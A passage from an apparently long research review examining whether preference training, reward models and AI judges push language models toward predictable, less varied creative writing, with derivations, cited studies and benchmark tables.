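| Stanford Human Preferences (test set) | Reddit votes | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (training set) | Reddit votes | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |

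Per token, the crowdworkers and the AlpacaFarm raters showed almost no preference for typical text. The Reddit votes favored typical text in one part of a dataset and less typical text in another part of the same dataset. Chen and colleagues drew only 1,000 pairs from each set, but the resulting margin of error of about 3 points is too small to explain that reversal. They also did not match the pairs on quality, so a real bias could be hidden if, for example, the better answers contained more specific and therefore less predictable detail. Still, the bias appears clearly in HelpSteer and barely at all in HH-RLHF, so it is hard to call it universal.

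The last column is below 50% in every row largely because people tend to prefer longer responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers it. The consequences of the bias depend heavily on which of the two measures of typicality is used.

### How a small bias could remove variety

Suppose that a rater's score is the sum of true quality and a bonus for typicality:

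$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model, which Zhang and colleagues also treat as the starting point for preference training. (They include a noise term as well, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) For a single prompt, training maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model:

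$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \,\right].$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no further gain. This requires $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ to have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Now replace $r$ with its two parts. The typicality bonus contributes a factor $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

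$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for all responses of equal true quality, so it cancels out. Among these responses, the probabilities are the base model's probabilities raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescaled to add up to 1. If raters have no typicality bias, the power is 1, and these responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. Any positive bias raises the power above 1, which favours the responses that were already most common.

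If the base model gives three equally good stories probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, squaring them (power 2) gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Chance that two requests get the same story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| Power 2 ($\beta = \alpha$) | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
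| Power 5 ($\beta = \alpha/4$) | 92% | 7% | 1% | 85% |

Stories B and C almost disappear at power 5, even though the raters in this example see no difference in true quality between the stories. Creative writing should be especially vulnerable to this effect, because many different stories can be equally good. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Chen and colleagues used to train Llama 2 7B with DPO, a weight of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7 and leave story A with 97%.

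However, the weight of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average, the bonus for a response of $T$ tokens is $(\alpha/T)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, and the power falls to $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. For stories of 300 tokens, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the power is about 1.02 instead of 6.7. The probabilities in the example would then change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 50.3%, 29.9% and 19.8%.

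A per-token bias could still affect the prose. Suppose one 300-token story is more predictable throughout than another, and its average log probability is 0.6 higher, about one standard deviation among the matched HelpSteer pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 30. The bias Zhang and colleagues measured might therefore make a model's sentences plainer without making it tell the same story every time. For that to happen, raters would have to favour responses that are more probable as a whole, but in the data of Chen and colleagues the preferred response was usually less probable as a whole.

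The derivation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but it may fall far short. Chen and colleagues calculated how four tuned models from 2023 and 2024 would have ranked the AlpacaFarm pairs after perfect training. The preferred response should have been more probable per token in 73% to 98% of pairs, depending on the model (median over several values of $\beta$). The actual figures were 53% and 54%. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a bias's effect than to how much variety a real model will lose.

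A model can lose variety even if raters have no preference for familiar text, because maximising the average score already pushes it to repeat itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues this. Suppose two stories have the same base probability, and raters prefer one of them 55% of the time for reasons unrelated to typicality. By the formula above, with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes the preferred story $(0.55/0.45)^{10} \approx 7$ times as often as the other.

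Both explanations could be true. Typicality bias predicts that, among stories of equal quality, those that were most probable before training will gain most during it. Researchers would need to test this prediction to tell the two explanations apart.

### What readers of fiction prefer

Older experiments show that people's liking for predictable text has a limit. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 passages from an early language model. Ratings rose with a passage's probability up to a point, then fell. The least probable passages were nonsense, and the most probable ones often just repeated the prompt.

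Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, found something similar for stories. They had GPT-2 continue prompts from r/WritingPrompts using several methods of choosing words, and asked people to rate the results for fluency and naturalness. The best-rated stories were about as predictable as an average sample from the model, while the worst-rated ones tended to be much more predictable. Today's models rarely get stuck in the loops that spoiled GPT-2's most probable text, so the point at which more predictability lowers ratings may have moved, but it still exists. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), the text generator with the second-best score for predictability came last when an AI judge compared the samples. The judge's rankings agreed moderately with people's.

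If ratings first rise and then fall with typicality, the case for a typicality bias is more complicated. A straight-line fit such as the HelpSteer regression can give typicality a positive weight if most responses lie on the rising side. The derivation then extends that line to the most probable response, where ratings may well be falling. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipate this by limiting their argument to meaningful responses of about equal quality, but a meaningful story can still bore its readers.

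The obvious experiment would give people pairs of equally good stories that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such pairs with Zephyr 7B, a small model from 2023, but found it hard. Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable but also made some of them incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and the next line is a question about how the river can be missing from the map. Pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability worked little better.

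The two researchers then rated eight of the pairs themselves without knowing which story was which. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs and more creative in six. This preference may reflect coherence rather than familiarity, since three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, though one of the more predictable ones also scored badly. With so few pairs, and only the researchers as raters, the result is weak evidence about readers in general. But it shows that a preference for stories that make sense can easily be mistaken for typicality bias, and the same could be true of the HelpSteer ratings.

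Published fiction avoids the problem of broken text, and popular and critical taste in fiction seem to differ. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier findings that prestigious novels are harder for language models to predict than popular ones, and that easier books get higher ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers' reviews. In the paper's own corpus of 9,089 novels published in the United States, canonical and highbrow books also differed linguistically from bestsellers. Sales and prizes depend on much more than prose style, so this is only indirect evidence about what readers enjoy.

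A surprising plot is different from surprising wording. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), people rated detective stories, some generated by AI and some real Hercule Poirot or Sherlock Holmes stories. Their enjoyment correlated strongly with how coherent and fair they found a story, but not significantly with how surprising it was by the study's own measure. They rated the real stories much higher than the generated ones for enjoyment, coherence and fairness, but did not find them clearly more or less surprising.

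Ratings also depend on who gives them. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five datasets in which 101 people had judged 1,471 stories, many of them by models from 2024 or earlier, and modelled each reader's choices separately. Most non-experts fell into a group whose choices depended mainly on readability and richness of language. Most experts fell into another, which gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. The study included a measure of predictability, but its method shows how much a feature helps to predict a reader's choices, not whether the reader wants more or less of it. If the annotators behind most preference data resemble the first group, their ratings would favour accessible prose, which is often, but not always, predictable.

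That difference between lay and expert readers also appears with newer models. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI models with writers trained in graduate writing programmes, both imitating the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers judged the excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on an author's own books, both general readers and readers with graduate training in writing preferred the AI's version, the general readers by a wider margin. AI-detection software flagged only 3% of these excerpts, against 97% of those from models given only instructions and examples in the prompt. The researchers didn't measure typicality, but readers evidently didn't prefer the AI writing because it sounded like an ordinary chatbot.

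## How well do reward models capture differing tastes in writing?

Lay readers and experts often want different things from fiction, and readers within each group disagree too. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, which can reflect how popular a style is but not that readers are divided over it. Training on that score can almost eliminate the less popular style. Standard reward models also do little better than chance at picking the more creative of two competent pieces of writing. Neither failing is itself a preference for bland text, although disagreement among readers could produce one.

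### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer stories in style A, which is spare and realistic, and 40% prefer style B, which is ornate and fantastical. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a gap between two scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

At the optimum of the penalised training objective, the odds of the model writing A are

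$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

If the base model writes both styles equally often, the first factor is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 1.5, so the trained model writes A 60% of the time, which is how often raters prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so the model writes A about 98% of the time.

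| Base model's share of style A | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly, so better preference data alone would not prevent it. They attribute it mainly to the starting model, whose leanings carry over into the trained one, as in the lower two rows of the table. A style that the starting model never writes stays at zero probability however many people like it. In an appendix, they calculate that with a small $\beta$ of 0.1, a response with more than 70% support ends up with over 99% of the probability.

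It is hard to say how lopsided real starting models are. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two older models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, and found that one response in a pair was usually far more probable than the other. They point out that differences in length may explain much of this. A model could also write two styles equally often even if any two stories differ enormously in probability.

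Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses. In theory, the trained model then matches the 60/40 split exactly, whatever the base model preferred. But models trained with the plain version sometimes produced gibberish, such as one repeated word, so they applied the new term only to responses with reasonably high probability under the starting model. This brought the two older models closer to the reward model's preferences, but they still didn't match them fully.

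Matching the 60/40 split in readers' preferences is not obviously the right goal. If each reader gets one story, a model that always writes A gives 60% of readers their preferred style, while a model that writes A 60% of the time does this for only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. If each reader gets two stories, the second model gives 76% of readers at least one story in their preferred style, while the first still gives 60%. Always writing A is again worse only when readers ask more than once.

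### Averaging over groups of readers

A 60/40 split in favor of A might mean that six readers in ten always prefer A, or that every reader prefers A six times in ten. If the preference data don't identify the raters, a reward model can't distinguish these cases. A model that writes only A would disappoint the same 40% of readers every time in the first case, and would suit everyone fairly well in the second.

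Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analyse the case in which raters belong to groups with different tastes. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the raters, a single reward model learns the weighted average

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_u \eta_u \, P_u(A \succ B).$$

Suppose that 60% of raters pick A nine times in ten, and the other 40% pick B nine times in ten. Overall, raters pick A $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of the time, which gives a learned score gap of 0.32 in favour of A. That gap describes neither group well, because the first group's own gap would be 2.2 in favour of A and the second group's would be 2.2 in favour of B.

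Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the reward model's error for a group has a minimum, which grows as the group's tastes become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. They also prove a minimum for how far the trained model falls short of the best model for that group, which rises as $\beta$ falls. They call this an impossibility result, but the name makes it sound stronger than it is, because no single model could be ideal for groups that want opposite things.

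The experiment with film reviews is more surprising because a short, positive review would have pleased both groups. The majority preferred positive reviews and barely cared about length, while the minority preferred concise reviews and barely cared whether they were positive. Yet training on a single reward produced text that was very positive but not concise. The paper proposes learning a separate reward for each group and training the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

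### Twenty-five ratings for each response

Most preference datasets have too few raters per response to show whether people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 31,250 labels from 2,296 people, with 25 people judging each item. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, it sorted responses from many models into 15 clusters and drew one from each, so that raters would see varied answers. People rated the resulting 750 responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality. They also compared 500 pairs of responses and could call the two similar.

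The researchers then checked how closely the average human rating tracked three kinds of automated score. Six reward models, all highly ranked on a standard benchmark, had an average correlation of 0.33 with it. AI judges, which were GPT-4o and a model called Prometheus under two sets of instructions each, averaged 0.31. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 would mean none.)

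The researchers then looked at responses of similar quality. Their main method removed responses with unusually high or low human ratings. The strictest setting kept 598 of the 750 responses, and the reward models' average correlation fell to 0.21. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 0.43 to 0.28. For the pairs, the researchers kept the 60% that people most often called similar. The best reward model's correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.21, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

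They also looked at responses that divided people, which they found by measuring how evenly the 25 ratings were spread over the scale (their entropy).

| Responses included | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 120 most disputed | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 60 most disputed | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 30 most disputed | −0.07 | 0.07 |

*Artificial Hivemind* concludes that automated scorers are poorly calibrated where responses are similar in quality or where tastes differ. But correlations usually fall when researchers keep only items with similar scores, even if the scorer is no worse. For example, height predicts weight much better among all adults than among adults within an inch of each other in height.

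The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If selection reduces the spread of the human ratings to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a correlation of $r$ should become

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

If the average ratings follow a bell curve, the middle 40% have about 30% of the full spread, so 0.33 should fall to about 0.10. The researchers used this kind of selection to check their main method, taking the most tightly grouped ratings from all prompts together. The drops they found are close to what the formula predicts.

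| Share of responses kept | Reward models: found | Reward models: predicted | AI judges: found | AI judges: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Narrower ratings could therefore explain nearly all of the fall. In another check that supports this explanation, the researchers took the most tightly grouped 40% within each prompt, which kept the differences between prompts, and the reward models' correlation fell only to 0.30.

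The same problem affects the disputed responses. A response whose 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 must average 3, so the most disputed responses all have averages near the middle of the scale. The smallest group also has only 30 responses, too few for firm conclusions, because a correlation based on that many has a margin of error of about 0.36. When disagreement is measured instead by the share of people who did not give the most common rating, the reward models' correlation for the 30 most disputed responses is 0.38, slightly higher than for the full set.

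The correlations also don't show whether reward models give clearly different scores to responses that people value equally, as the researchers worried. Correlation ignores the size of the differences between scores. A reward model that gave such responses nearly equal scores, but in a random order, would be behaving well and still have a correlation near zero.

The low correlations on the full set are more informative, because individual tastes average out there and reward models still explain only about a tenth of the variation in human ratings. Combining 50 prompts could partly explain the low correlations, since reward models are trained on comparisons within a prompt and their scores may not be comparable between prompts. But the pairs avoid that problem, and the reward models did no better on them overall, with correlations mostly below 0.25.

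A much simpler score, based on how predictable each response was to 56 language models, did better than the reward models. Its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.36. For the pairs of responses to the same prompt, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.46. People who rated these open-ended answers therefore tended to favour predictable text, as the HelpSteer raters did. Coherence could again explain this, since the responses came from models of very different ability and the weaker ones probably wrote more muddled text. Most of the 56 models were assistants, so their probabilities reflect post-training as well as ordinary usage.

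### Good writing without the errors

The prompts in *Artificial Hivemind* included requests for mottos and paragraphs about global warming. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on writing alone. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, from eight broad genres including fiction, poetry and advertising.

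Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automated filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A text earned 3 if it was original and well enough written to publish, 2 if it was competent but predictable, and 1 if it followed a rigid formula. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, their scores differed by at least a point and their lengths didn't differ too much. In a typical English pair, the better text scored 3 and the other scored 2.

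Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Three others write out their reasoning before judging, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English.

| Reward model | English, all genres | English fiction | Chinese, all genres | Chinese fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard* | | | | |
| AceMath 7B | 46.8% | 33.9% | 53.5% | 54.9% |
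| RM-Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 62.9% | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 46.8% | 33.9% | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| *Reasoning first* | | | | |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 56.5% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 62.5% | 58.6% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8% | 89.6% | 73.3% | 86.4% |

Comparing 52.7% with 81.8% exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because the first figure is an average over four models and two languages, while the second is one model's result in its better language. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% over both languages. Two of them have 7 billion parameters, yet their English scores differ by 25 points, so something other than reasoning must matter a great deal. General-purpose AI judges that reason at length had no consistent advantage on this benchmark either.

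Ying and colleagues note that reward models reach 95% accuracy on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a standard test that emphasizes safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. They infer that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors and have little basis for choosing between two texts without them. This is plausible. If most losing responses in the training data are wrong, unsafe or off the point, a reward model can predict raters' choices well without learning anything about style. But RewardBench and WritingPreferenceBench also differ in their prompts, genres and raters, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of errors. A better test would be to add errors to some of the WritingPreferenceBench texts and measure how much accuracy rises.

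Length probably does not explain the poor results. The better English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840 (the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790), so a reward model that simply favoured longer text would probably have done better than chance. The loose matching on length should therefore have helped the reward models, and may have raised the most accurate model's score.

The figures for separate genres need more caution. Ying and colleagues stress that AceMath picked the better text for only 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs, but two correct choices out of 11 would give that percentage, so the sample may have been very small. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics. The published English results for AceMath and Skywork Gemma are identical in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error because the two models are unrelated.

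### Does any of this favour bland writing?

WritingPreferenceBench includes only pairs on which most annotators agreed, so it doesn't test whether reward models can represent differing tastes. It comes closer to testing whether they prefer bland text. The losing text in a typical English pair is competent but predictable, so a reward model that favoured such writing would pick the winner in well under 50% of pairs. The average of 52.7% looks more like no preference either way. Training with a reward model that scored both kinds of writing equally wouldn't by itself make stories more predictable or more original, because equal scores leave the starting model's mix of the two unchanged.

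Only the 33.9% for English fiction looks like a preference for the duller story. If the figure is right, the reward model chose the less creative story in about two-thirds of the pairs. But the figure appears in the two suspect rows, at least one of which is probably wrong, and RM-Mistral favored the more creative story almost as strongly.

Preference collapse doesn't favour bland writing as such either. It favours whatever the majority likes, which could be grisly horror.

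Differing tastes could lead to bland text even if no reader likes it best. Suppose that a third of readers love noir, a third love fairy tales and a third love satire, and that each reader dislikes the other two styles. Every reader ranks a mild, inoffensive story below their favourite style but above the two they dislike. The mild story therefore beats each style in two comparisons out of three, while any two of the styles tie with each other. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for the three styles and $\log 2$ for the mild story. If the base model writes all four kinds equally often, training with $\beta = 1$ makes the mild story 40% of the output. With $\beta = 0.1$, the mild story is $2^{10}$ times as likely as each of the others and makes up 99.7% of the output.

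The example works only if readers dislike other styles more than they dislike mild writing. If they found the mild story duller than a good story in any style, it would lose every comparison. Finding out which is closer to the truth for fiction requires data that record who made each choice.

Researchers could test more directly whether reward models are biased toward bland text by using the *Artificial Hivemind* data, which include human ratings, reward scores and predictability for the same responses. A biased reward model would give higher scores to the more predictable responses among those with the same prompt and the same average human rating.

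## Do AI judges and creative writing benchmarks reward predictable stories?

AI judges tend to rate stories by AI models above stories by people, and a leading rubric for judges doesn't score whether a story's ending is easy to guess. There is much less evidence that judges reward stories *for* being predictable. The most direct test tracked two small models through post-training and did not detect a growing preference for predictable writing. The best-known creative writing rankings also don't reward variety across a model's stories, so a model could top them while repeating itself.

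### How the main rankings score a story

The voting site Arena has a separate ranking for creative writing. Users submit their own prompts, and the site turns their votes into Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley–Terry scores. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) measured creative writing with Arena's ranking and two that use AI judges, EQ-Bench Creative Writing and the Mazur benchmark. They found that scores on all three rise with a model's general ability, most strongly on Arena.

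Arena's votes may favour a strong first impression. Surge AI, which runs a competing leaderboard with expert writers as judges, complains that users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and so reward confident prose and polished formatting. Quick readers miss slips such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Surge AI has an interest in criticising Arena, but its complaint fits the rater habits that Lambert lists, including giving extra weight to the opening of a response.

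The third and current version of EQ-Bench Creative Writing has new prompts because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart in the second, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), a Japanese-language guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation. The new prompts target things that models do badly, such as humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual first-person narrators. Each model answers 32 prompts three times, producing 96 pieces. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores each piece on a rubric, then compares the model's work with that of similarly ranked models on nine criteria and marks each win with one to five plus signs. The leaderboard's Elo rating comes from these comparisons.

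EQ-Bench is designed to penalise predictable writing. One of its nine criteria is "Interesting and original", and another is the avoidance of clichés in characters, dialogue and plot. The benchmark's designer also cuts every piece to 4,000 characters to reduce the effect of length, and asks the judge to penalise showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. According to the documentation, some biases remain. The judge may prefer its own writing or the stock phrases of AI models in general, and it marks down models that lean towards erotica.

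The Mazur benchmark, by the developer Lech Mazur, gives a model ten elements to work into a story, including a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Seven AI judges scored every story from 0 to 10 using 16 questions about plot, originality, cohesion and the use of the required elements. The benchmark has since dropped these absolute scores. AI judges now compare two stories at a time, and each model is rated relative to the others in the pool. A model's rating can therefore change when its stories have not, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, stopped updating its copy of the results.

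None of the three ratings depends on how much a model's stories differ from one another, so the complaint in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* about the benchmarks of 2024 still applies to these rankings. EQ-Bench comes closest to an exception. It has one column for how often a model repeats words and phrases in its 96 pieces and another for phrases that AI models overuse, but neither counts toward the rating. A model could also retell one plot in different words without doing badly on either.

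EQ-Bench collects three answers from each model to every prompt, which would be enough to check for repetition, but the judge assesses each answer separately. Repetition is harder to see in the Mazur benchmark because its required elements make stories differ on the surface. Stories about a beekeeper and a submarine will look different even if the model gave them the same plot.

AI judges agree with readers fairly often. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues found that the best off-the-shelf judge they tested matched human preferences on 73% of pairs of Reddit stories. The disagreements would matter most if the judge favored the same kind of story in all of them.

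### Guessing the ending a hundred times

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, argue that AI judges overlook narrative tension. The EQ-Bench rubric has 22 criteria, and none of them asks directly about tension. Sui and colleagues doubt that an extra criterion would help, because they find that judges reward urgent language and labelled emotions without checking whether the story actually withholds anything. Their alternative, called 100-Endings, measures how long a story keeps its outcome hard to guess:

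1. A program stops after each sentence, from 10% to 99% of the way through the story. (It joins very short sentences to the next one.)
2. At each stop, the language model Qwen3 32B reads the story so far and writes 100 separate guesses at how it will end.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, compares the guesses with the rest of the real story. A guess counts as a match only if its events overlap with what happens, so a similar theme is not enough.
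4. The share of guesses that fail is the "no-rate" at that stop:

$$\text{no-rate}(i) = \frac{\text{guesses at stop } i \text{ that do not match}}{100}.$$

5. The story's score is the average no-rate over all its stops.

Suppose two stories each have four stops. The first has no-rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15, so its ending becomes obvious halfway through and it scores 0.60. The second has no-rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60 and scores 0.83.

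In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village," for example, a married man walks a dinner guest home through the snow, and she shows him her tiny flat. With 91% of the story told, 45 of the 100 guesses at the ending were still wrong. A guess that he reaches out only to touch the curtain matched the real ending, but a guess that he pulls her to him did not.

Sui and colleagues compared fiction from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories, and stories that ten leading models wrote for EQ-Bench. They used EQ-Bench's rubric scores but not its Elo ratings, most of which still came from an older judge.

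| Stories | EQ-Bench rubric (0–100) | Average no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar (amateur, uncurated) | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading AI models | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 |

The AI stories had the highest rubric scores and the lowest no-rates. The difference in no-rates was greatest near the end, where Qwen was wrong about 61% of the time for the magazine's stories and 22% for the AI stories. Uncertainty also fell sooner in the AI stories. Within ten stops of a peak, their no-rate fell to 23% of the peak on average, compared with 52% for the magazine's stories. Sui and colleagues report that neither length nor genre explains the order of the groups.

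They conclude that the rubric is missing something, because they find it implausible that a model's unrevised first draft could be better than fiction that a professional worked on for months and an editor selected. That is reasonable, but it relies on the magazine's reputation, because no readers compared the two sets of stories. The rubric also includes following instructions, which is an awkward criterion for fiction written without a prompt. The magazine's average also combines widely varying scores. If the judge scored all 261 *New Yorker* stories, the published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 23 points, compared with 5 or 6 for the AI stories. Many of the magazine's stories must then have scored higher than the typical AI story, while others scored very low.

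The rubric scores look more like indifference to tension than a preference for obvious endings. Among the three human collections, the rubric and the average no-rate give the same order, with the least predictable collection at the top. Among the models, GPT-5.2 had both a higher rubric score and a higher no-rate than the two Claude models that Sui and colleagues examined closely, although the difference in rubric scores was small. (The judge is also a Claude model, so a preference for its own family can't have been very strong here.)

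Better evidence comes from an attempt to make AI stories tenser. A language model split a published story into seven scenes and noted how each one worked. The writing model then adapted that outline to a new idea, planned what to reveal and what to hold back, and wrote the story from the plan. It wrote stories for the same 32 EQ-Bench prompts.

| Model | Rubric: prompt only | Rubric: with planning | No-rate in the last fifth: prompt only | No-rate in the last fifth: with planning |
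|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.9 | 81.8 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 81.2 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Late endings became significantly harder to guess for all three models, while no rubric score changed significantly. A judge that rewarded predictable plots should have given the planned stories lower scores. With 32 stories per row, the margins of error are 1 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a small penalty.

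One problem with 100-Endings is that a language model, Qwen, guesses the endings. Earlier comparisons found that AI models write similar stories, so Qwen may guess another model's ending easily because it would have written the same one. A human reader might find that ending less obvious. Sui and colleagues reduce this problem by using Qwen only to evaluate stories, not to write them, but this doesn't remove the tendencies Qwen shares with other models.

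In a small check against human readers, five expert annotators rated the tension of six AI-written stories. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the no-rate, but with only six stories, a correlation would need to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The automated matching in step 3 did better, agreeing with the majority of three annotators on 68% of 600 guesses, almost as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

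Unpredictability also differs from tension, since an incoherent story would get a high no-rate. Good stories can score low. Joy Williams's "The Fellow", a surreal story with a talking dog and a flood that carries off a guest at a writers' retreat, had a no-rate of only 0.403, well below that of the average AI story. Sui and colleagues explain that it has little plot, and that small revelations repeatedly make the ending guessable for a moment before another twist. They recommend using 100-Endings alongside a measure of quality.

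### People and an AI judge on the same stories

*Spoiler Alert* compares stories that had different audiences and purposes, and most of its evidence comes from language models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and an AI judge score the same 200 short stories. Half were human stories drawn at random from a collection of r/WritingPrompts posts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 of the other 100, using a different set of prompts from the same collection.

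The 115 human raters and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without being told who wrote them. The judge scored each dimension in a separate request so that a high mark for fluency would not influence its mark for originality.

| Dimension | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
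| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two sets. They rated the AI stories significantly higher only for elaboration and authenticity (a genuine, personal voice), while the judge rated them significantly higher on all 11 dimensions. On average, the judge scored the AI stories 0.40 points higher, compared with 0.14 points for people.

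For overall creativity, though, the judge's gap of 0.10 is no larger than the people's gap of 0.11. The judge's gap is statistically significant because the judge's scores hardly vary. It gave every AI story full marks on six of the dimensions, including creativity and originality, so it may prefer AI stories more strongly than the scale can show. These scores would also be useless for choosing among the five models, since a clichéd AI story and an inventive one would both get a 5.

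Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. Their data show a preference for AI writing in general, or for something AI stories tend to have. The study used only one judge, released in late 2024, before any of the five models that wrote the AI stories, so newer judges may behave differently.

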